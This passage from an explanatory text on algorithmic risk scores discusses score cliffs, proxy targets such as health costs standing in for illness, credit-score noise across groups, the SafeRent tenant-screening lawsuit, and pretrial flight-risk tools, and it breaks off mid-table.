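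In *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022) imagine two neighbours, Alex and Barbara, whom the police arrest on the same day for the same nonviolent crime. They are the same age, used to do similar jobs for the same employer, and are now unemployed. Alex moved into her home seven months ago and Barbara moved into hers a month later. A real tool, which Ohio developed for decisions about people awaiting trial, adds two points for unemployment and one for having moved in the past six months. Scores of 0 to 2 count as low risk and 3 to 5 as medium, so Alex is low risk with two points and Barbara is medium risk with three. Under a California law that voters blocked before it took effect, a court would generally have had to release Alex before her first hearing but could have kept Barbara in jail.

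Two cut-offs combine here. The tool records whether somebody moved within the past six months, but not how long ago. The extra point matters only because Barbara already has two. A third neighbour who moved in on the same day as Barbara but has a job would score one point and count as low risk. Barbara would have scored two if the police had arrested her a few weeks later.

A finer scale for moving dates would remove one of the cliffs. The other is harder, because a court that must either release or detain a person has to draw the line somewhere, and moving the line only changes which people fall close to it. Intermediate options such as supervision make each step smaller. Bambauer and colleagues similarly suggest that a credit card company could add categories between ordinary and top customers at little cost.

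Bambauer and colleagues don't think every cliff, or sharp difference in score between similar people, is a mistake. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, at sixty-five. A lender's model might score poorer applicants of sixty-four noticeably lower than those of sixty-six, because an illness could ruin someone without insurance. Smoothing the scores around sixty-five would make them less accurate. But a cliff that a model has learned may stay hidden until somebody tests for it, so they recommend that organisations look for cliffs and investigate the reasons for them before deciding whether to remove them.

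### A right to be an exception

Organisations usually justify a model by its performance on a large test set and then apply it to each new person, presuming that it fits. Cen and Raghavan argue that when a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should instead presume that the person is an exception, and impose the harm only when sufficiently confident that she is not. For minor harms, a cursory check would be enough.

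In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime. *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) went further. Sandra Lockett had waited in the getaway car while an accomplice shot a pawnbroker. Like a form with too few fields, Ohio law let the judge spare her life only on a few narrow grounds, which did not include her age or her minor part in the crime. The Supreme Court overturned her death sentence, holding that the sentencing court must be free to consider any aspect of a defendant's character and record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defendant offers as a reason for mercy.

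Cen and Raghavan propose three factors for judging whether a decision respects the right. *Individualization* is how much of the relevant information about a person the rule uses. The Ohio risk tool records that Barbara moved recently but cannot record why. *Uncertainty* is the doubt that remains, both epistemic and aleatoric, and *harm* determines how much doubt is tolerable. In an extreme example, a court must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because it might commit murder. The court could use every fact available at birth and still be far too uncertain to justify confinement.

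The right does not depend on proving a mistake, which is often impossible. If Barbara stays in jail, she can't show what she would have done outside. A court that detained people by tossing a coin would violate the right in every case, including the ones it decided correctly. A careful decision might turn out to be wrong without violating the right.

The proposal gives no figure for sufficient confidence and no scale for harm. The word "exception" also fits some cases badly. Of the 1,000 people with a 20% risk of reoffending, the 800 who would not reoffend are hardly exceptions, and a high standard of proof is what protects them.

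The presumption also doesn't settle what to do when both choices harm somebody. Releasing all 1,000 people leads to 200 offences, many with victims who had no part in the court's decision. A council with too few engineers can't presume that every tenant is an exception, because each same-day visit makes someone else wait. Cen and Raghavan partly allow for this, since a decision-maker could defend itself by showing that the alternative would harm others disproportionately. That defence would probably apply to most decisions about scarce resources, so the right looks strongest when the state is deciding whether to punish or confine one person.

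### Individual judgement generalises too

Schauer, who emphasised that rules must fit some cases badly, also challenged the contrast between statistics and individual judgement. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argued that people also rely on generalisations when they judge individuals, even if they don't notice.

Suppose a magistrate learns from Barbara that she moved to be near her sick mother, and concludes that she will stay in town. He has used a fact that the tool lacked, but it helps him only because people with a sick parent nearby tend not to leave. The same point applies to Bell's screensaver. Trusting the witness makes sense because people who look at a screen usually get its colour right, which is also a generalisation, though a very reliable one.

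A 1960 American aviation rule barred airline pilots from flying once they turned sixty, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. As Bell points out, the rule also barred pilots who were safe to fly, and medical records would have separated risky pilots from safe ones better. But a doctor who reads a heart trace is generalising too, by comparing the pilot with earlier patients. The examination is better than the age limit only because its generalisations are more accurate.

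Cen and Raghavan accept that people rely on averages too, but argue that a model applies the same average quickly and in many places. A candidate whom one recruiter underrates may impress the next, but if many employers use the same hiring software, it may reject her everywhere. A model's mistakes are also harder to anticipate, because a change to its input that a person would barely notice can reverse its prediction. These are good reasons to worry more about a widely used model than about a single recruiter, but they don't show that individual judgement is free of generalisation.

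The magistrate does have the advantage of being able to consider a fact that nobody anticipated, while a model's inputs are fixed before Barbara arrives. But like anyone who can depart from a rule, he may make new mistakes by doing so.

People therefore cannot be owed a judgement free of generalisation because, as Schauer argues, nobody can make one. One can still demand greater certainty where the harm would be greater, but there is no reason to demand it only of software. If the magistrate detains Barbara because she seems nervous and, in his experience, nervous people run, he too is applying a rule from past cases to her, and his rule has no published error rate.

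## When the measured target is not the thing that matters

A risk score can be calibrated and as accurate as the data allow, and still predict something other than the outcome that matters. Accuracy tests compare the score with a recorded outcome, such as an arrest, a hospital bill or a second telephone call. The people responsible for the decision often care about something harder to record. Anything measurable they use in its place is a *proxy*.

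### Proxy features and proxy targets

A *proxy feature* stands in for a trait of the person. In the council's boiler model, age could stand in for frailty. A *proxy target* stands in for the outcome, as repeat calls stood in for harm from cold. Credit history is a proxy feature when a landlord uses it to judge whether someone will pay the rent. A missed court date is a proxy target when a court wants to know who will flee.

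Training limits the damage from a bad proxy feature. If the council did have records of harm, it could train its model to predict harm, with age as a feature. A fit man of eighty would get too high a score. But if many eighty-year-olds were fit, the forecasts for them would often be wrong, and training would give age less weight. If the council added a question about medical conditions, and the answers predicted harm better than age did, the trained model would rely on them instead. Some scores would still be wrong, but the developers could see from the records how often.

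A bad proxy target gets no such correction, because errors are measured against the target itself. Suppose 100 tenants, 50 old and 50 young, are all in danger from the cold. Within a week, 30 of the young tenants will ring back, but only 10 of the old ones. A model that predicts who will ring back, without using age, gives them all a score of 40%, which is just enough for the same-day list, so everyone gets an engineer. When the developers add age, the model gives the young tenants 60% and the old ones 20%. Both figures are correct, and the average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20, so the model has improved by every measure the developers have. But the 50 old tenants are no longer on the same-day list, although they are still in danger.

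Better forecasts of a proxy target can still improve decisions. If tenants in danger ring back more often than other tenants, a good forecast of repeat calls will identify more of them than guessing would. But any accuracy that comes from separating people who complain from people who don't will send engineers to the wrong flats.

### Checking what a score measures

Psychologists use the term *constructs* for things they can't observe directly, such as depression. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test or model measures the construct its makers intended. One part of it is *discriminant validity*, which requires that the test or model not measure something else instead. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a tool for diagnosing depression. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the tool might look successful while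 mostly detecting anxiety, and some patients would get the wrong treatment.

A simple way to check construct validity is to take people with equal scores and compare them on a second, independent measure of the construct. If two groups have the same depression score, but clinicians who interview them find one group much more depressed, the score doesn't mean the same thing in both groups. A simple check of discriminant validity is to give the questionnaire to people who are anxious but not depressed. If they score as high as depressed people, the questionnaire doesn't distinguish depression from anxiety.

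Another check, which needs no data, is to list things that could change the target without changing the construct. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a data scientist who did this for length of hospital stay as a measure of how sick someone is. A patient might spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. Coston describes a British system for detecting benefit fraud in which the same check would have exposed a weakness. The Department for Work and Pensions used inaccurate claims as the target, but people also make inaccurate claims by mistake.

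### Health costs as a measure of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, checked a commercial product for this kind of fault. Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. According to industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

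At the large academic hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

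The researchers had the scores, the features, the target and the patients' medical records for 2013 to 2015. They compared insured patients, 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The software predicted its target, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

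The algorithm did badly when judged by health. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on how often somebody sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The difference in blood sugar control alone corresponded to a 30% difference in the risk of death, according to estimates from earlier research.

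Both sets of results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The gap averaged $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions, and was still $1,144 among people with the same specific conditions. The system also spent more on emergency visits and dialysis for Black patients, and less on surgery and specialists.

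Obermeyer and colleagues draw on other research for possible reasons why less was spent on Black patients. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children. Black patients have reason to distrust the health system, and some doctors perceive their pain differently. The hospital's data can't show how much each reason contributed. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of spending had to rank Black patients below equally sick white patients. Leaving race out of the features didn't prevent this, because the disparity was in the target.

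To estimate the effect on access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would not necessarily reach that share, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody can know in advance, and it never brought in a sicker white patient from below the threshold.

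### Changing the target

A separate experiment better shows the effect a different target can have. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target, all without race as a feature. They looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
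|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Someone who compared the models only on costs would choose the one that predicts total costs and have no reason to suspect a problem. When the model predicts chronic conditions instead, the top group accounts for about a quarter less of the costs but 40% more of the chronic conditions, and its share of Black patients nearly doubles.

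The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a new target that combined health with costs. They kept the features and the training process the same, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were still working on a version for general use.

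The company had reasons for its original choice. The programme was partly meant to reduce costs, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. But evidence suggests that such programmes mainly prevent emergencies and don't reduce costs overall.

A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the ones with the greatest needs. A dying patient might have more conditions than anyone else on the list and gain little from an extra nurse. Predicting benefit directly would mean estimating how each patient would do with and without the programme, which is much harder than predicting who will be ill.

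### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Few organisations have blood tests to compare with their scores. Coston proposes a test for cases where nobody can observe the intended outcome. It asks whether a model predicts an acceptable stand-in for that outcome better than it predicts something it has no business predicting. For a law school, the acceptable outcome might be good grades and the unacceptable one a student's race. Both have to be yes-or-no facts. The test has four steps:

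1. Convert the model's score into two separate forecasts for each student, one of good grades and one of race, using data set aside for this purpose.
2. Calculate the loss for each forecast.
3. Subtract the loss for grades from the loss for race.
4. Check whether the differences across all students are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

If the losses for race are reliably higher, the model has discriminant validity with respect to race. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting race, or the sample may be too small to tell. When several outcomes are acceptable, the test ranks each student's losses instead of subtracting them.

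Coston applied the test to a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but not for race, which the data recorded only as white or non-white. For 91% of students, race had a lower loss than any of the three acceptable outcomes. Coston also tried a version that was penalised in training if a second model could work out a student's race from the first model's internal representation of the student, but it did not pass either.

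The 91% figure probably overstates the problem, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white, without using the model, produces an average squared error of 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065. The same approach gives an error of 0.25 for an outcome that half the students have, such as above-median grades. Predictions of race therefore have a much lower error even before the model contributes anything. Coston recalibrates the forecasts for each outcome to account for how common it is, but this doesn't remove the advantage.

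The measure of separation that the Dutch inspectors reported for OxRec doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. By this measure, the model that scores students separates them much better by race than by the outcome its developers trained it to predict. A white student outscores a non-white one 89% of the time, but a student with above-median first-year grades outscores one with below-median grades only 63% of the time.

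Coston also tested COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, with rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome and being under twenty-five and being Black as the unacceptable ones. The test did not establish discriminant validity for either. The result for race narrowly missed statistical significance (0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025), and the result for age was far from significant. But only a third of the people in the top tenth of scores were under twenty-five, so young people were presumably a small minority overall, and age may have had the same head start as race did in the law school data. COMPAS separates people by rearrest and by youth about equally well (0.70 and 0.69 on the same measure), which is a reason to doubt that it measures much beyond youth, but not proof.

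Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS measures crime, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and police arrest members of some groups more often for the same behaviour. A score could predict rearrest much better than race does and still partly measure policing.

Somebody also has to choose the right unacceptable outcome to test for. Comparing the care-management software's scores by race would probably have shown little, because white patients' average score was at the 50th percentile and Black patients' was at the 52nd. Comparing illness with spending would have been useful, but only someone who already doubted the target would have thought to do it.

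### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Developers get some targets by paying people to label examples. A company that wants to detect dress code violations could ask these labelers whether each outfit breaks the code, or it could ask whether each outfit includes a short skirt and have a program apply the rule. The two methods should give the same answers if the rule depends only on features like this.

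Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules, covering clothes, school meals, dogs in a block of flats and online comments. Each rule prohibited three things. A dog was unsuitable, for example, if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label each one under each of two methods. One group answered three questions about features without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. The other group read the rule, decided whether the example broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision.

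The questions about features produced more violations under all four rules. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the rule were less likely to report that the feature was present. Another group answered the feature questions after learning what the answers were for, such as deciding whether a dog would suit a small indoor space. Their labels still differed from those of people who had judged violations directly.

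The two methods disagreed most often on borderline cases, which Hart called the penumbra. Their results differed significantly for 38% of all the meals and for 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and compared their predictions with the judgements of people who had read the rule. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted violations more often. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from throwing away at least half the training data.

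Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether someone broke a rule. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small factual mistake, but declaring that it breaks the rules could make somebody lose their home. The study didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, penalizing false accusations more heavily in training might narrow the gap.

People can disagree about which labels are right. Someone who values strict enforcement could argue that the people who had read the rule were too lenient, and the researchers leave open whether it is better to establish facts before judging. But if a company wants software to decide as its own staff would, feature labels are the wrong training target. The size of the gap may differ outside the experiment, because the participants were online workers in the United States and Canada judging imaginary cases,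 and the researchers had picked examples in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present.

### How data scientists choose a target

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they usually started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. The researchers call this *bricolage*, a term the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used for making do with the materials at hand. Textbooks on measurement instead advise researchers to define a construct first and then collect data that capture it.

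The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, but also one that a model could predict well, that colleagues could understand, and that would take few resources to maintain and work at other sites. They were often flexible about validity, especially when they thought little was at stake. Several were stricter about predictive performance, and one continued with a project only if the model reached 0.7, about the level that COMPAS reaches for rearrest. Guerdan and colleagues think performance was treated more strictly because a single number can summarise it, while validity takes several kinds of evidence.

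When the standard for accuracy is fixed but the one for validity is flexible, researchers will tend to choose targets that are easy to predict. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but found this hard to predict and switched to kidney disease, which was closely related to the blood measurements available as features. The new model could do well partly because its features came close to measuring its target. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about using the model on patients.

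Another interviewee wanted to measure the work ethic of new university students. The team predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. A student whose grades fell because she was looking after a sick parent would look lazy by this measure. But the interviewee checked the measure and found that students with low work ethic scores were more willing to copy homework. The work ethic scores also matched later records of who stayed at university and graduated.

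Sometimes a fault appeared only after people started using the system. A company that marked essays on a six-point scale tuned its model with the most common accuracy measure in the field. The model almost never awarded a six, and some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get one. The company changed the measure so that a perfect score was possible.

Other faults never show up in accuracy figures. A healthcare team built a model to find patients with undiagnosed coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. One of the team's data scientists then realised that doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill, but the clinic wanted to screen everybody. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

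The researchers found these fifteen people through professional contacts, and each person described their own work. Their accounts can't show how common each practice is, but they help explain why a sensible team might settle on health costs, which insurers already record for every patient.

### The case for using proxies

Without a proxy target, it would often be impossible to build a model. Nobody observes most crimes, and whether a false benefit claim is fraud depends on what the claimant intended. Officials deciding without a model can't observe these things either, so they would also rely on proxies.

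Even when someone can measure the true outcome, the result may come too late or take too many resources to collect. One data scientist Guerdan and colleagues interviewed worked on software for teaching mathematics and wanted to know whether clearer wording helped weak readers. Only a few schools could supply reading test scores, and further tests would have taken up lesson time. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how pupils handled an early lesson, and checked it against the test scores it did have. It then used the estimates for other pupils and found that the clearer wording had helped weak readers considerably.

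The team used the proxy well because it knew what the proxy stood for and had measured how closely the two matched. This check is informative only if the schools with test scores resemble those without, and it should cover different groups separately. Health costs and illness are closely correlated across all patients, so cost looked like a good target until somebody compared Black and white patients.

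A flawed proxy can still do better than the process it would replace. In the care-management study, 1.3% of the patient records belonged to people who had enrolled, and those records accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that enrolling the same number of people with the highest predicted costs would have covered 4.7%. But it would also have reduced the share of Black patients among those enrolled from 19.2% to 17.2%. The comparison isn't a fair test of doctors' unaided judgement, because the software prompted them to consider certain patients, and enrolment also depended on practical matters such as which clinic someone attended.

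Selecting patients by predicted illness would have covered 7.6% of the chronic conditions, and 29.2% of the patients selected would have been Black. The hospital's records already contained all the data needed to build a model that predicts illness. The results therefore support using a proxy but do little to support using cost as that proxy.

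## Credit scores in lending and housing

A credit score is a number that lenders use to judge how likely someone is to repay a debt. In the United States, credit bureaus such as TransUnion keep a file on each borrower. The file consists mostly of lenders' reports about loans and credit cards, and a model turns it into a score. The best-known scores are FICO and VantageScore.

A credit score usually predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. The features come from the borrower's credit file: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much of the available credit the person uses, and the mix of loan types. Income isn't a feature, and lenders check it separately.

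Credit scores are typically scaled so that each increase of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people with a score of 600 repay for each one who defaults, and that every additional 40 points doubles this ratio. The chance of default is then 1 in 11 (9.1%) at 600, 1 in 21 (4.8%) at 640 and 1 in 41 (2.4%) at 680.

Credit scores are designed to predict repayment, which is close to what lenders mostly care about. Scores still serve some borrowers worse than others, for reasons that predicting a different outcome wouldn't remove. Landlords also use credit files, but the connection between those files and what landlords care about is less certain.

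### Why some people's scores are less accurate

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested VantageScore 3.0 on mortgage applicants. They linked TransUnion files on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 with property records and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

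The two economists checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on a debt other than a mortgage, such as a credit card or car loan, in the two years after applying. They could not use mortgage default for everyone because lenders had turned down many of the applicants, and leaving those people out would have tested the score only on people lenders had approved. Among applicants who did get a mortgage, falling behind on other debts was closely related to defaulting on the mortgage.

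The researchers measured accuracy the same way the Dutch inspectors did for OxRec, and found it was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for everyone else. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for people with higher incomes.

The gap might come from the model. Minority borrowers are a small part of the training data, and American law forbids using race as a feature, so a single formula might fit the majority and misfit others. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from the files of 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 features. They trained a separate model for each group, and in another version gave the groups equal weight in training. Neither change affected the gap much. The separate models relied on similar features in similar ways, so tailoring the formula to each group could improve little.

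Differences in credit files account for roughly half the gap in the score's accuracy between minority and other applicants. The score's accuracy was 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen accounts but only 0.72 for people with one or two. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made future defaults harder to predict.

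The rest of the gap appeared mainly among people with no past default. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often lack, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that unstable incomes make some people's defaults harder to predict whatever the file contains, but their evidence is only suggestive. Uncertainty from an unstable income is largely aleatoric, unlike the epistemic uncertainty from a thin file.

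### What equally precise scores would change

A noisy score can lead a lender to reject a reliable borrower even if the score isn't biased against her. Suppose the average applicant rates 50 for reliability, a lender approves anyone it estimates at 60 or more, and one applicant's file indicates 70. Because the file is noisy, a sensible lender estimates her reliability at between 50 and 70. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the applicants' reliability, the file gets half the weight, the estimate is 60, and she gets the loan. If the noise has 2.2 times the standard deviation of the applicants' reliability, the file gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2.2²), or about 17%, the estimate falls to 53, and she is rejected.

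Blattner and Nelson estimated the figure of 2.2, which is how much noisier scores are for minority applicants, using a model of lenders' decisions. The model required the default rate of people who only just qualified for a loan, which they measured from the extra loans banks make before regulatory examinations. American regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more applicants shortly beforehand. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three default, the default rate for people who only just qualified is 30%. The actual rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so there was no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard.

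The economists then recalculated approvals as if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, without changing anyone's actual risk. Lenders had approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. With equal precision, the minority rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from applicants whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

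For low-income applicants, the gain was only 0.8 percentage points, partly because better scores also exposed borrowers who should not have got a loan. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision would remove about half of the disparities for disadvantaged groups, but for approval rates this holds only for minority applicants. The estimates also assume perfect competition between lenders.

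In another simulation, lenders could see only the credit score. The gap between the groups in mistaken refusals grew, which suggests that lenders' other information, such as income and home equity, currently makes up for some of the noise in the score. A more sophisticated scoring formula would not help much, because the missing records don't exist. People with short credit histories also tend to remain in that position, because they can't build up a record of repayment if lenders refuse them.

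*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, a 2025 conference paper, reports a median credit score of 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans. The gap in average scores is 97 points at age 30 and still 92 at age 60. These gaps are larger than those in earlier studies that inferred race from postcodes. They don't show how much of the difference is noise, since a low score can be accurate.

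### Mary Louis's application

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. Her housing voucher, which a public agency pays directly to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan screened applicants with the SafeRent Score, which runs from 200 to 800. The company required a score of at least 443, according to the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Louis scored 324, according to *Landmark Case Challenges AI in Housing*, an online article that credits the Guardian.

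Metropolitan rejected Louis. She offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least sixteen years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result, and she took a less attractive flat that cost $200 more a month. This is the plaintiffs' account, from the *Amended Complaint* (2022) that Louis, another tenant called Monica Douglas and a local charity filed against SafeRent and Metropolitan. The claims against SafeRent never went to trial.

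### Which part of the system failed

The SafeRent Score differs from an ordinary credit score. SafeRent told landlords that it chose and weighted the score's features by how well they predicted "lease performance", meaning how someone behaves as a tenant. If the company fitted the weights to records of real tenancies, credit history was only a proxy feature, and training would have limited its weight. Otherwise, nothing would have limited it. According to the *Amended Complaint*, SafeRent discloses neither the weights nor its specific data sources.

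The score's inputs included credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. The plaintiffs say that it used little information about past rent and none about vouchers. If the rent was $1,600, Louis's own share would have been $496, so the landlord would have lost 31% as much from a missed payment as it would with a tenant without a voucher. A landlord that accepts a 10% chance of a missed payment from other tenants could accept a 32% chance from her for the same expected loss. The agency also pays more if a tenant's income falls, which makes a missed payment less likely. This calculation leaves out damage to the flat and the cost of evictions.

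Landlords consulted SafeRent when choosing the minimum score, but they didn't know how the formula worked and couldn't change it. They received the score without the details behind it. Metropolitan therefore made its decision much as lenders did in Blattner and Nelson's second simulation, with nothing to offset an error in the score.

But refusing to look at references was Metropolitan's own policy. Another company, Corcoran, rejected Monica Douglas over her credit history and an eviction. Douglas explained that she was evicted because her landlord wanted the flat for a relative, and that an earlier landlord had housed her for 26 years without problems. After a housing group took up her case, Corcoran accepted her.

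Louis might have got the flat if the model had included her voucher as a feature, if applicants with vouchers had faced a lower threshold, or if a member of staff had been allowed to read her references. Her case therefore involves missing information and a rule that did not fit her. The objective may also have been misspecified, but nobody can establish that without knowing what data SafeRent used to set the weights.

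### SafeRent's answer and the settlement

SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was not a landlord and did not make housing decisions. It also argued that the plaintiffs had no figures on whom landlords had turned away. The plaintiffs had shown that Black and Hispanic people and people on low incomes tend to have lower credit scores, but credit history was only one part of the formula. Metropolitan added that national figures were not evidence about applicants to its own buildings.

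In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Kelley (2023) let most of the case proceed. A court must accept the plaintiffs' factual claims at that stage, so she decided only that the facts, if true, could amount to unlawful discrimination. The plaintiffs claimed that SafeRent alone controlled the formula and that landlords acted on its results. She dismissed the claims under state consumer-protection law because the plaintiffs had not described the egregious conduct it covers.

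SafeRent and the plaintiffs then settled. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied any wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Fortune (2024) reports that a federal judge approved the settlement that November, and that SafeRent agreed to roll back parts of its screening products that the plaintiffs considered discriminatory. The settlement did not resolve whether SafeRent's scores complied with the law or whether they predicted who would pay the rent.

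### Does credit history predict rent?

The argument for checking credit is that people who fall behind on one bill may fall behind on another. Blattner and Nelson's results offer some indirect support, because people who defaulted on cards and car loans were also more likely to default on a mortgage, which, like rent, pays for a home. SafeRent's marketing went further, claiming that tenants with high scores "pay on time, treat the property with care, and stay for longer periods", and that an applicant with a score of 395 would generally do better than one with 385. Outsiders can't check these claims without the underlying data.

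Some landlords also value the simplicity of a score. The *Amended Complaint* quotes one who considered the process fair and good for applicants' privacy, because staff saw only whether the score was high enough. Every applicant faces the same threshold, with or without a voucher.

The plaintiffs argue that credit scores predict missed loan payments, and that tenants pay their rent before other bills. They cite a 2019 Federal Reserve survey. Among people who expected to miss at least one bill, 45% expected to miss a credit card payment and only 23% expected to miss rent or a mortgage payment. This is good evidence that an unpaid card bill overstates the risk to a landlord, but it doesn't show that credit history is useless. If 2% of tenants with good credit and 6% of those with bad credit missed their rent, credit history would help predict missed rent, even though 94% of the tenants with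 bad credit would pay.

Properly testing the score's construct validity would require rent records for tenants at every score, with voucher holders counted separately. Landlords who screen by score can't collect such records, because a landlord who rejects everyone below 443 never learns how an applicant with a score of 324 would have paid. Douglas is an accidental exception, since she moved in despite her score and had paid on time up to the date of the complaint, but one tenant is very little evidence. Landlords who don't screen by credit could provide much better evidence.

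Credit history probably gives landlords some useful information about tenants who pay the full rent themselves. The case for using it is much weaker for voucher holders, because a public agency pays most of their rent and adjusts its share to their income.

### The law in the United States

Landlords may generally use credit data. Kelley notes that the Department of Housing and Urban Development allows them to reject applicants for poor credit in certain circumstances, and the plaintiffs did not dispute this. The main limit in this case was discrimination law. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that a policy can violate the Fair Housing Act through *disparate impact* if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification, even if the harm is unintended. The federal act covers race but not source of income, so the claim that the score discriminated against voucher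 holders as such relied on Massachusetts law.

It is less clear when a screening company, rather than a landlord, is liable. Kelley held that the Fair Housing Act could apply to SafeRent. But six days earlier, after a trial over a different screening product, a federal court in Connecticut had ruled for the same company, under its former name CoreLogic. That court found that the plaintiffs had not proved that the company itself made housing unavailable.

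The federal government sided with Louis in 2023. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. An executive order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court, so tenants can still bring such cases themselves, but they have less reason to expect federal help.

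## Missed court dates used as a measure of flight risk

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what should happen to the defendant until the trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as a location-monitoring device, demand money as security (bail), or refuse release. According to *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), the decision is supposed to depend on whether the defendant is likely to endanger the public or to stay away from court. Lawyers usually call the second possibility "flight risk". The algorithms that many courts now use predict something much broader, *failure to appear*, which means missing a court date for any reason.

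Setting bail often has the same effect as refusing release. In *Defining Flight Risk*, law professor Gouldin (2018) cites a finding that nine in ten defendants who stay in jail until their felony (serious crime) case ends are there because they can't afford bail. A New York judge set bail at $3,000 for Kalief Browder, who was sixteen when police arrested him. His family couldn't pay, and he spent three years in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Gouldin points out that a boy from a family with so little money was unlikely to flee.

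### From a court record to a score

One of the best-known tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a charity, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. By 2015, thirty-eight jurisdictions used it, including the states of Arizona, Kentucky and New Jersey. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from an organisation that supports courts using the tool, lists nine features used to predict three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The judge weighs the scores along with other information and may depart from them.

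Four of the features count towards the score for missed dates:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
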